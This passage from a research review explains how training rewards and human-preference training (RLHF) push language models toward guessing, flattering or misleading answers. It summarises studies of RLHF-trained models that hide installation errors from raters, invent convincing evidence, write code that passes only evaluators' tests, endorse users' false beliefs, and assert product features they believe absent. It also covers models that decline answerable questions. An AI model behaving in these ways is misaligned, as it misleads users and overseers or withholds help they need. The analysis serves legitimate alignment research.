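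Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a point for declining those. The reward was still either 1 or 0, but "I don't know" was now sometimes the correct answer. The three larger models declined between 79% and 85% of the unanswerable problems, while the smallest declined only 4%. Accuracy on ordinary problems usually fell by a few percentage points at most, but it fell by as much as 10 on one competition. The improvement carried over to unanswerable factual questions.

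*AbstentionBench* (2025) provides some evidence from a fuller training process. It tested versions of Tülu 3 saved after successive stages of post-training. Learning from example answers and then from human preferences made the model better at declining most kinds of unanswerable question, but the last stage, which rewarded answers a program could check, made it worse at this. Reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working but still gave a definite final answer.

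These experiments support the training claim for binary rewards. They don't show that public leaderboards led any company to use such rewards. Developers have a reason to use them even without leaderboards, because binary rewards make models better at mathematics and programming.

### Rewards that leave room for doubt

Penalising errors during training can make a model abstain too often. With the one-point penalty, Llama's share of correct answers fell below its starting level, and Qwen abstained on 83% of questions. Gao and colleagues traced this to groups of replies that contain errors and abstentions but no correct answer. In such a group an abstention always scores above average, and these groups are common early in training. The model can therefore learn to abstain on nearly every question before it learns which ones it can answer.

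Their own method varies the reward for abstaining from question to question. If any reply in the group is correct, the model evidently has some chance of answering correctly, so an abstention loses a point, as an error does. If none is correct, an abstention gains a point. Training starts with a stage that mixes in binary rewards to build up accuracy, then applies the new rule to every question. Llama ended with 42.7% correct and 16.7% wrong, a net score of 26.0, compared with 23.4 for the fixed penalty and 12.6 for the binary reward.

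Damani and colleagues let the model guess but make it state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 or 0 for the answer, minus the squared difference between *q* and that 1 or 0. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

***p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*²**

The expected score is highest at *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². The model therefore does best by giving its most probable answer and reporting the actual chance that the answer is right. If asked for a stranger's birthday, it would name a date and say it was about 0.3% confident.

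They trained one model with the new reward and another with the binary reward, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% with the new reward and 63.0% with the binary one. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points with the new reward and 37 with the binary one. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 21 points with the new reward, 46 with the binary one and 40 for the original model.

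A model's behavior after training can be quite different from what the reward makes optimal. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that gives short answers full credit for being correct or for expressing uncertainty, and nothing for being wrong. The best policy would be to abstain on everything, since that always earns full credit. Yet after training, the model Qwen3-8B still answered about 45% of the questions in a test about obscure subjects. The guessing threshold indicates whether a reward favors guessing or abstaining, but it is a poor predictor of how much a model's behavior will change.

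### Can a model tell when to abstain?

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the whole account. They argue that hallucination comes from the transformer itself, which must always produce a next word and represents only associations between words. In their view, a transformer has no access to what it does or doesn't know, so no reward could teach it when to abstain, and if it writes "I don't know", it is only reproducing another pattern of text.

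Their own remedy is an external program that checks a proposed answer against a structured store of facts and makes the model abstain if the answer fails. They report that this prevented all false answers in their tests. This is good evidence that outside checks work where such a store exists, but it doesn't show that rewards are useless.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on the test about obscure subjects, and from 49.4% to 60.9% on GPQA. Abstaining at random would not have raised accuracy, so the model has a usable signal of which of its answers are likely to be wrong, whether or not this counts as knowledge. The signal is far from perfect, since most of the model's answers about obscure subjects were still wrong.

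### The cost of frequent abstention

A model can also reduce errors by declining questions that it could have answered. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested three small models, fine-tuned to abstain, on questions that came with retrieved documents. For one of them, Trust-Align 3B, fine-tuning raised the rate of correctly declining unanswerable questions from 35.7% to 89.3%. But the fine-tuned model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. The original model had correctly answered 43.2% of the answerable questions that the fine-tuned one declined.

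Larger commercial models can abstain just as often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half the questions. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model that abstains should at least suggest where the user could find the answer.

A user who can easily check an answer may well prefer a doubtful guess to no answer, and a provider whose chatbot declines half of all questions may lose customers. Reducing errors can also cost the provider money. For example, the agreement check described earlier calls the model three times per question instead of once.

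Scores that penalise errors can hide this problem. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) scored 36 models on 6,000 difficult questions, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. They acknowledge that a model that never answered would have come fourth.

Open rubrics partly answer this objection, because they test the same model at several penalties. A model that abstains on everything scores zero at all of them, including L = 0, where other models gain points by guessing. To do well at every penalty, a model has to guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain more as the penalty rises. Training may be able to find a reasonable balance. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers significantly without severely reducing performance,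 particularly in larger models.

### Tests that now penalise errors

Some developers and testers have begun to count errors against a model. Kalai and colleagues attribute the net score used above to Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Under this score, guessing is worthwhile only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. They consider it a better measure than accuracy, but not suitable for every subject.

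*AA-Omniscience*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, uses the same scoring, multiplied by 100. Models are told that abstaining is better than answering wrongly, but not how large the penalty is. When it launched in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, and answered 36% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 answered 39% correctly but gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, which works out to a score of about −10.

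Kalai and colleagues doubt that separate hallucination tests can achieve much while the main leaderboards still reward guessing. One main leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' overall index, has since changed its scoring. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, 10% of the index depends on accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5% on the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right.

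The resulting threshold depends on the model. Suppose a model gets 40% of the questions right, gets 24% wrong and abstains on the other 36%, for a hallucination rate of 40%. If it correctly answers one more question, both its accuracy and its hallucination rate rise, because the same errors are now a larger share of the questions it doesn't get right. A right guess therefore gains about 0.10 − 0.05 × 0.24/0.6² = 0.067 per question, and a wrong one loses about 0.05/0.6 = 0.083. Guessing raises the index only if the answer is more than about 56% likely to be right, which is slightly higher than the threshold under the net score. But the same index gives 10% of its weight to HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam graded only on correct answers, where a wrong guess still does not lower the score.

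## When does training on human preferences favour a false answer?

Human raters sometimes prefer a wrong answer to a right one, whereas even a test that rewards guessing never gives a wrong answer more credit. Developers rely on raters when a request has no answer key, such as a request for advice or an explanation, and RLHF then trains the chatbot to produce more of what the raters preferred. Whether this makes false answers more common depends mainly on the raters' choices.

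### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every reply a score, and the difference between two scores determines how often people choose one reply over the other:

**chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))**

Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. A reply that leads by 0.5 wins about 62% of the time, one that leads by 1 wins 73%, and one that leads by 2 wins 88%. The formula also gives the lead from the win rate. If A wins 62% of comparisons, its lead is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(62/38), or about 0.5. Training a reward model means finding the scores that best reproduce the raters' choices.

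These scores reflect the truth only as far as the truth affects which reply people choose. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the example of a user who asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that the answer is probably yes. In fact it is no. Suppose one reply endorses the user's belief, another corrects it, and raters prefer the endorsement 62% of the time. The endorsement then gets a reward 0.5 higher than the correction, even though it is false. (This percentage and the others in the example are hypothetical.)

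### From scores to a new model

RLHF doesn't usually make a model give the highest-scoring reply every time. The standard objective also includes a charge for moving away from the starting model, which is the model as it was just before RLHF:

**average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model**

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The number β sets how strongly training favours high rewards.

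Suppose the starting model endorses the belief about muscle 30% of the time and corrects it otherwise. Suppose also that the correction gets a reward of 0, the endorsement gets 0.5, and β is 2. If the model doesn't change, the objective is 0.15. If it endorses the belief every time, the reward is 0.5 but the penalty for changing is 0.60, so the objective is −0.10. The objective is highest, at 0.21, when the model endorses the belief 54% of the time.

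There is a general formula for the best compromise:

**new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(β × reward)**

Here, multiplying the endorsement's probability of 0.3 by exp(2 × 0.5), or 2.72, gives 0.82, while the correction's stays at 0.7. Dividing 0.82 by the total of 1.52 gives the endorsement a new probability of 54%. If raters instead prefer the correction 62% of the time, the multiplier is 1/2.72 and the endorsement's probability falls to 14%.

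| β | Endorsement if raters prefer it 62% of the time | Endorsement if raters prefer the correction 62% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no RLHF) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 21% |
| 2 | 54% | 14% |
| 5 | 84% | 3% |
| 10 | 98% | 0.3% |

So RLHF can make the same false answer more or less common, depending on which answer the raters prefer. With enough optimization pressure, even a modest majority like the raters' 62–38 split leads the model to give the preferred answer, true or false, almost every time rather than 62% of the time.

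### Agreement and reward

A real model can endorse or correct a belief in many ways, and the reward varies from one reply to the next. Shapira and colleagues derive a rule that covers this case. Let A be 1 for a reply that endorses the user's false belief and 0 for any other reply, and let W be the reply's multiplier, exp(β × reward). Averaging over the starting model's replies, the new rate of endorsement is the average of A × W divided by the average of W. The old rate is the average of A. Subtracting one from the other gives

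**change in endorsement = covariance of A and W / average of W**

because the covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when endorsing replies tend to have larger multipliers than the rest. Endorsement therefore rises if the covariance is positive and falls if it is negative.

Since A is always 0 or 1, the covariance equals the starting share of endorsements, times the share of other replies, times the gap between the two groups' average multipliers. In the example this is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1), or 0.36. Dividing by the average multiplier of 1.52 shows that the share of endorsements rises by 24 percentage points, from 30% to 54%.

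The rule gets simpler when β is small, because exp(β × reward) is then close to 1 + β × reward. The change is approximately

**β × 0.3 × 0.7 × (average reward for endorsing − average reward for correcting)**

With β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 0.5, endorsement rises by about one percentage point. Whether light training raises or lowers endorsement therefore depends only on which group of replies has the higher average reward.

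The starting shares matter too. If the starting model never endorses the belief, RLHF has nothing to amplify, and if it does so 1% of the time, β = 2 raises this only to 2.7%. A model that is confident of the facts whatever the user believes is therefore fairly safe, at least under moderate pressure. (With β = 10, the 1% would become 60%.)

Shapira and colleagues prove that endorsement need not rise when raters usually prefer it. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in average reward equals the average log-odds of an endorsement beating a correction, so a few heavy defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose four in five endorsing replies are tactful and beat a correction 70% of the time, while the rest are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Endorsements win 56% of all comparisons, but their average reward is 0.24 lower than that of corrections. Light training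 therefore makes endorsement very slightly rarer.

Heavier training has the opposite effect. With β = 2, the fawning replies almost disappear, the tactful ones become much more common, and endorsement rises from 30% to 65%. A developer who checked only the average rewards would have predicted that endorsement would fall.

The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons and a training algorithm that reaches the exact optimum. People's choices also may not fit a single set of scores, for example if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four replies in which the raters' average log-odds favour endorsement but the best-fitting scores favour correction. They also prove that this reversal can't happen if the raters' bias is large enough compared with the errors in the fit.

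### What public reward models prefer

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using trivia questions and questions about common misconceptions. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 replies with instructions to support the user's position and 64 with instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the replies.

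The supportive replies had a higher average score than the corrections on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and the corrections scored higher on the rest. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had about 17 times as many parameters as the smallest.

These percentages may partly reflect style, because replies written under the supportive instruction could also be warmer or more assertive, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Commercial developers often use larger reward models trained on private data, and these models may behave differently.

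The researchers then tested whether the reward gap predicts how a model's behaviour changes. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N replies and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This requires no training, but like training it favours high-reward replies, and it does so more strongly as N grows. If every endorsement outscored every correction, a model that endorses a belief 30% of the time would do so in 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 76%, of its best-of-four answers.

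The replies came from a model that had not supplied any of the original 128, so the prediction was not circular. As N grew, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward gap favoured agreement, and less often on the others. This is good evidence that the sign of the gap matters.

The researchers also found that one model was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts after RLHF than before it. This can happen even if most reward gaps favour corrections, because the overall change depends on the size of each shift as well as its direction. But a comparison of one pair of models is weak evidence of how common such increases are.

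### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops RLHF from making endorsement more common:

**λ = (1/β) × ln(average multiplier for endorsing / average multiplier for correcting)**

If this value is negative, no penalty is needed. In the example about muscle, the penalty is ½ × ln(2.72), or 0.5, which exactly cancels the endorsement's higher reward and keeps endorsement at 30%. They prove that, among all models that endorse the belief no more often than the starting model, the resulting model is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, so the penalty disturbs the other effects of RLHF as little as possible.

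However, it does not reduce the original 30%. A developer who wanted fewer false answers could set a larger penalty. In this example, a penalty of 1 would reduce endorsement to 14%, but it would also depart further from ordinary RLHF.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers also derive a single penalty that keeps the average endorsement rate at its level before RLHF. Suppose raters prefer the endorsement 62% of the time on half the prompts and the correction 62% of the time on the other half. With β = 2, RLHF would raise the endorsement rate from 30% to 54% on the first half and lower it from 30% to 14% on the second. A penalty of about 0.1 brings the average back to 30%, but the rate is still 49% on the prompts where raters favour endorsement.

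Any penalty for agreeing with false beliefs needs a program that can detect agreement, which is hard when a reply only hints at agreement or fails to object. Training may teach the model to agree in ways the program misses. The penalty also requires someone to know which beliefs are false. Developers can write training prompts around known facts, but what the model learns must then generalize to other subjects.

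Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They point to a 2024 experiment by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found that best-of-N selection then produced less sycophantic answers.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Even a rater who doesn't want agreement can reward a falsehood if they can't see that it is false. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of what an AI system did. The rater forms a belief about the rest and chooses the reply or action that seems better on average. RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything, so it trains the system to do what looks best to the rater.

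In one example, an assistant has to install the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, the software that lets programs do calculations on the card. The rater sees only a log. Installing just the drivers is worth 1 point, and installing both is worth 11. A failed CUDA installation is worth −4 if the log shows the error. The assistant can also install CUDA with a command that hides error messages, and a hidden failure is worth −5.

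A log that mentions only the drivers could therefore mean either that the assistant stopped there or that CUDA failed and the assistant hid the error. Suppose the rater considers these equally likely. The rater then values the log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. If half of all CUDA installations succeed, the assistant's options compare as follows.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
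|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Installs CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Showing errors is best, but RLHF selects the assistant that hides them because a hidden failure looks worth −2 to the rater, while a visible one is worth −4. If the rater were suspicious enough to believe that a short log means a hidden failure with probability above 5/6, a short log would look worse than an error message, and RLHF would select the assistant that shows errors.

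Lang and colleagues call hiding errors deceptive inflation. They define it as behaviour that, compared with the truly best behaviour, makes the rater overestimate the system's results more and also looks better to the rater. Here the rater overestimates the results of the assistant that hides errors by an average of 1.5 points, compared with zero for the assistant that shows them.

A rater who is too suspicious can cause a different failure. Suppose only 10% of CUDA installations succeed, so the assistant should stop after installing the drivers, which earns 1 point. A rater who is 90% sure that a short log means a hidden failure would value this at −4.4. RLHF therefore selects an assistant that attempts the CUDA installation and shows the error when it fails, which is worth −2.5 on average. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, in which the system makes the rater underestimate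 its work less but does worse work as a result.

Their theorem shows that these are the only two ways to go wrong in this setting. How good a behaviour looks, minus how good it is, equals the rater's average overestimate minus their average underestimate. If RLHF selects behaviour that looks better than the best behaviour but is worse, this difference must be larger for the selected behaviour than for the best one. That requires a higher overestimate (deceptive inflation), a lower underestimate (overjustification), or both.

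The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log. It applies only if what looks best to the rater differs from what is best, and it doesn't show how often that happens. Lang and colleagues trained systems on small examples like this one, using a simulated rater. In the CUDA example, the systems switched from hiding errors to showing them at the predicted level of rater suspicion.

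An assistant that hides an error message has not stated a falsehood, and Lang and colleagues set aside systems that report on their own work in words. But the same calculation applies to a factual answer that a rater can't check. Suppose a correct birthday scores 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0. If a rater thinks a confident date has a 60% chance of being right, the rater's expected score for it is 0.2, so RLHF favours the date over "I don't know". If the model is guessing at random, the date's true expected score is about −0.99.

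The definition of deceptive inflation does not refer to intent. Co-author Scott Emmons says in episode 33 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024) that this was deliberate. The definition covers behaviour that a system learns by trial and error, even if the system has no model of the rater's mind. Emmons compares deceptive inflation to a child who sweeps dirt under the couch, and overjustification to a child who keeps carrying the broom past the parents while they are trying to watch television.

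The definition depends heavily on the comparison with the best behaviour. Filan points out that a system could mislead a rater without counting as deceptive if the best behaviour would mislead them more. A system could also count as deceptive if the best behaviour would teach the rater a great deal and the system taught them less. Emmons says the team considered letting people choose their own standard of comparison but worried that a poor choice would distort the results. He also believes the theorem would fail for an arbitrary standard.

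### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy trained models without human ratings in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (August 2026). They used the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Dražen Prelec published in 2004 for surveys in which nobody knows the right answers. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. An answer earns points if it is more common than the respondents predicted, and a prediction loses more points the further it is from the actual result.

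Here the respondents are 64 replies from the same model to one true-or-false question. The user pushes for a particular answer, and some of the replies may give that answer because of the pressure.

An example shows why giving in loses points. Suppose that on half the questions 80% of the model's honest replies would be "false", and on the other half 20% would be. When the model reaches "false", the question is probably of the first type, so its best prediction is that 68% of replies will be "false". When it reaches "true", its best prediction is that 32% will be. On a question of the first type, the geometric mean of these predictions across all replies is 58.5%. Since 80% of the replies are "false", that answer scores ln(80/58.5), or +0.31. "True" scores ln(20/37.2), or −0.62. On a question of the second type, the two scores are swapped.

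A reply that reached "false" has an 80% chance of being about a question of the first type. Giving that answer has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.31 − 0.2 × 0.62, or about +0.13. Switching to "true" to please the user has an expected score of −0.43. The score for the prediction averages −0.13 either way, so the expected total is 0 for the honest answer and −0.56 for switching.

Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a large enough group, a sycophantic reply earns less on average than an honest one. This holds even if some of the other replies are sycophantic too. The proof makes three assumptions about the model:

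- Its replies behave like survey respondents who draw their honest answers independently from the same distribution and share the same expectations about that distribution. No answer is ever completely ruled out.
- Each honest answer is evidence about what the other honest answers will be.
- Each reply either gives its honest answer or repeats the user's view, and which of these it does is independent of the honest answer.

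A reward calculated without checking the truth can only reward a model for honestly reporting what it believes. Mytsyk and colleagues write that their results "say nothing about correctness", because the reward would preserve a mistaken belief. The reward would also be just as high if every reply gave the opposite of the model's honest answer, though a model that starts out mostly honest is unlikely to end up doing this. Mytsyk and colleagues do not prove that training with this reward makes a model less sycophantic.

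In their main experiment, they trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open-weight model, on 800 questions and tested it on 100 others, with and without a user's opinion. After training, the opinion changed 4% of the model's answers, down from 23%, and accuracy when the opinion was included rose from 80% to 93%. Rewarding correct answers directly did about as well. Fine-tuning on examples with known answers did slightly better with about one-eightieth of the computation, so the method is mainly of interest when nobody knows the correct answers.

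The effect was less reliable in other models. With the ordinary prompt, flips fell by 9 points in Phi-3, though the researchers had to pick a version of it by hand, and rose slightly in three other models. The explanation is also uncertain. When the researchers rewarded only the predictions, the first model's flips still fell by about 14 points, which their theory can't explain because that part of the score doesn't depend on the answer. When they rewarded only the surprisingly common answers, the model ended up giving the same answer to nearly everything.

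### Would more preference data help?

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) makes a much stronger claim about sycophancy under RLHF: "No amount of preference data can eliminate this problem." Cheng argues that what people want from a reply depends on many things at once, including accuracy, tone and the user's purpose, and that a choice between two replies reduces all of this to one bit of information. Agreement with the user is simple enough to be learned from such choices, so, in Cheng's account, the reward model learns it. Cheng considers criticisms of a reply different because errors are separate and checkable, and a list of prohibitions can eventually be complete. This is a position paper, with no experiments or formal proof.

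Cheng is right that more data of the same kind won't correct a bias. If raters prefer an endorsement 62% of the time, 100 comparisons estimate this with a typical error of about 5 percentage points and a million with an error of about 0.05. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of 62%, so the reward model becomes surer that the false answer is better. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same distinction. If stress or fatigue shifts raters' choices at random, the effects cancel out as data accumulates, but a lasting shift in one direction ends up in the reward. (Whether working conditions really shift raters' choices in this way is a hypothesis they propose to test.)

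Preference data can also help. If raters prefer the correction, the same Bradley–Terry calculation shows that RLHF makes the false answer rarer. Lang and colleagues also restate an earlier theorem that if raters see everything and choose according to true value, with Bradley–Terry noise, enough comparisons reveal the difference in value between any two outcomes.

A narrower version of the claim does hold. Lang and colleagues prove that in some cases the true values can't be determined even from unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of what the rater believes. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors. Comparisons can therefore reveal only an average of the two values, and a system that learns from them could conclude that hiding errors is desirable. A fuller log would supply the missing information.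 In another of their examples, the ambiguity disappears once the developer accounts for the rater's limited view.

Asking raters what is wrong with a reply, as Cheng recommends, doesn't avoid these problems. A rater who believes that muscle turns into fat won't mark agreement with that belief as an error, and no rater can tell whether a stranger's birthday is wrong without a record of it. The method may still help if it makes raters check facts they would otherwise ignore. Cheng accepts that prohibitions can't fully specify qualities such as helpfulness and tone, and would still use preferences for those.

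Who rates the replies may matter more than how many ratings there are. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people might prefer a reply that endorses a user's mistaken belief because it feels more supportive or because they share the belief. Covering both sides of a debate wouldn't necessarily correct for either, since raters could favour agreement with whichever side the user takes. The effect of shared belief should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, as when a chatbot's user gives a thumbs-up. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent people, but they have not tested this.

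## What happened when models were trained on human approval?

RLHF amplifies agreement with a false belief mainly where agreeing replies earn higher rewards, so its effect in practice depends on which replies raters choose. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 pairs of replies from hh-rlhf, a public collection of comparisons that Anthropic gathered to train assistants. The researchers had GPT-4 label how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and how well the reply matched the user's views, then used the labels to predict which reply the rater had picked.

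Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. But truthful replies also had an advantage, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Even an advantage this small could matter after heavy training. With β (the strength of RLHF) at 10, a 56% chance of being preferred would multiply the odds in favour of such a reply by about 11.

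The researchers also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions. For each misconception, they generated 4,096 replies that agreed with the user and kept the one a reward model scored highest. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored this reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers, who couldn't look anything up, also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

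The effect on the models is less clear. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies gave in to users' wrong answers less often. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly tailored its feedback to what users liked and repeated more of their mistakes. It was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

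### When agreement is the right answer

Agreeing with a user isn't a fault if the user is right, so in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) judged both whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each reply endorsed it. They used a language model for both judgments, after checking that it matched human judgments about 92% of the time on whether a reply had endorsed a claim inappropriately.

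The analysis covers three collections of human preferences. In hh-rlhf, crowd-workers imagined they had written the request and picked the more helpful reply. On the Chatbot Arena website, users enter prompts and vote between two models' replies. Community Alignment was designed to capture diverse values and has raters from five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how often people preferred the more agreeable reply minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

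| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters preferred agreement only weakly overall, and ties were the most common result in all three collections. In two of them, raters favoured agreement more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral or interpersonal one was invalid. These results weaken the simple explanation that raters like flattery and models learn to supply it. However, the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid claims is large, and it comes from people judging replies to their own prompts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a reward model could learn from cases of appropriate agreement to reward agreement in general.

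### More approval without more accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people evaluate models before and after RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the other task, the model wrote a Python program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could write and run their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct judgments.

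Collecting a human rating for every reply during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used substitutes. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments (the specific reward) and one trained on Chatbot Arena votes (the general reward). For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests, because the students mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

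| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups. In the first, the readers did worse than chance. Carelessness doesn't explain this, since readers used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

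After RLHF, when the reading model defended a wrong answer, it invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to inspect but passed the evaluators' tests. In one example, its program passed all the tests a student wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program for the same problem failed the student's first test but passed 58.3% of the official ones.

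Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. These models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore seems to come from using a reward that doesn't match the truth, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found problems in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), but the training program cut them off after fewer than 500. For roughly 86–88% of the questions, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The model being trained therefore often couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model, which received none of the passage, couldn't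 have recognised it. About the only way to earn more reward was to argue better.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the whole passage. They also replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and let it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. In their rerun of the original code, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. It didn't fall with the newer model, even with the cut passages, so the original result may depend on the older model too.

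They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the other two models, though they found that the programming set-up cut off about a third of its problems as well. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but argue that this experiment gives little evidence of how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

Wen and colleagues' reply appears in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that such cuts are common when computing power is limited, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The second point is reasonable, since Lang and colleagues' theory is about this kind of rater. But it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer, which a developer would normally try hard to avoid.

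The people in the study saw the full passage and were misled. So the experiment still shows that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate if nothing in its training distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, but it is poor evidence of how often that happens.

### Indifference to truth

In the 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter wants to make an impression and doesn't care whether the statement is true. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues tried to measure this indifference in language models.

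Their main test is a simulated shop. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but can see only the prices. The assistant has a table of the products' features. The researchers edited the table to list the cheapest product as having the feature or lacking it, or to leave this unspecified. They compared assistants before and after training on the preferences of a simulated customer. A larger language model played this customer and judged each conversation before learning whether the purchase was good.

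The table shows what Llama-3-8B claimed about the feature before and after this training.

| Information given to the assistant | Claims it is present | Claims it is uncertain | Claims it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Liang and colleagues summarise the change with Cramér's V, a measure of association between two sets of categories. It is 0 if the assistant's claims have no connection with its information and 1 if the information completely determines the claims. For a table with three rows and three columns,

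**V = √(χ² / 2N)**

where N is the number of conversations and χ² measures how far the counts are from what one would expect if there were no connection. After training, the assistant claimed the feature was present in 83.4% of all conversations. With no connection, that figure would be the same in every row. The actual figures were 97.8%, 84.5% and 67.9%, which are much closer together than they were before training. V fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

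V could have fallen because the assistant got worse at reading its table, or because it read the table correctly and made the claim anyway. To find out which, the researchers asked the model about the feature in a multiple-choice format and treated the probability it gave each option as its belief. After training, the model's beliefs had deteriorated much less than its claims, and it often claimed a feature was present even when it gave this a low probability. Liang and colleagues infer that the model still knew the truth but was no longer committed to reporting it.

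The paper also defines a "bullshit index" as 1 minus the size of the correlation between a model's beliefs and its claims. A model scores near 0 if it always reports its beliefs or always asserts the opposite. Training raised the index by 0.285.

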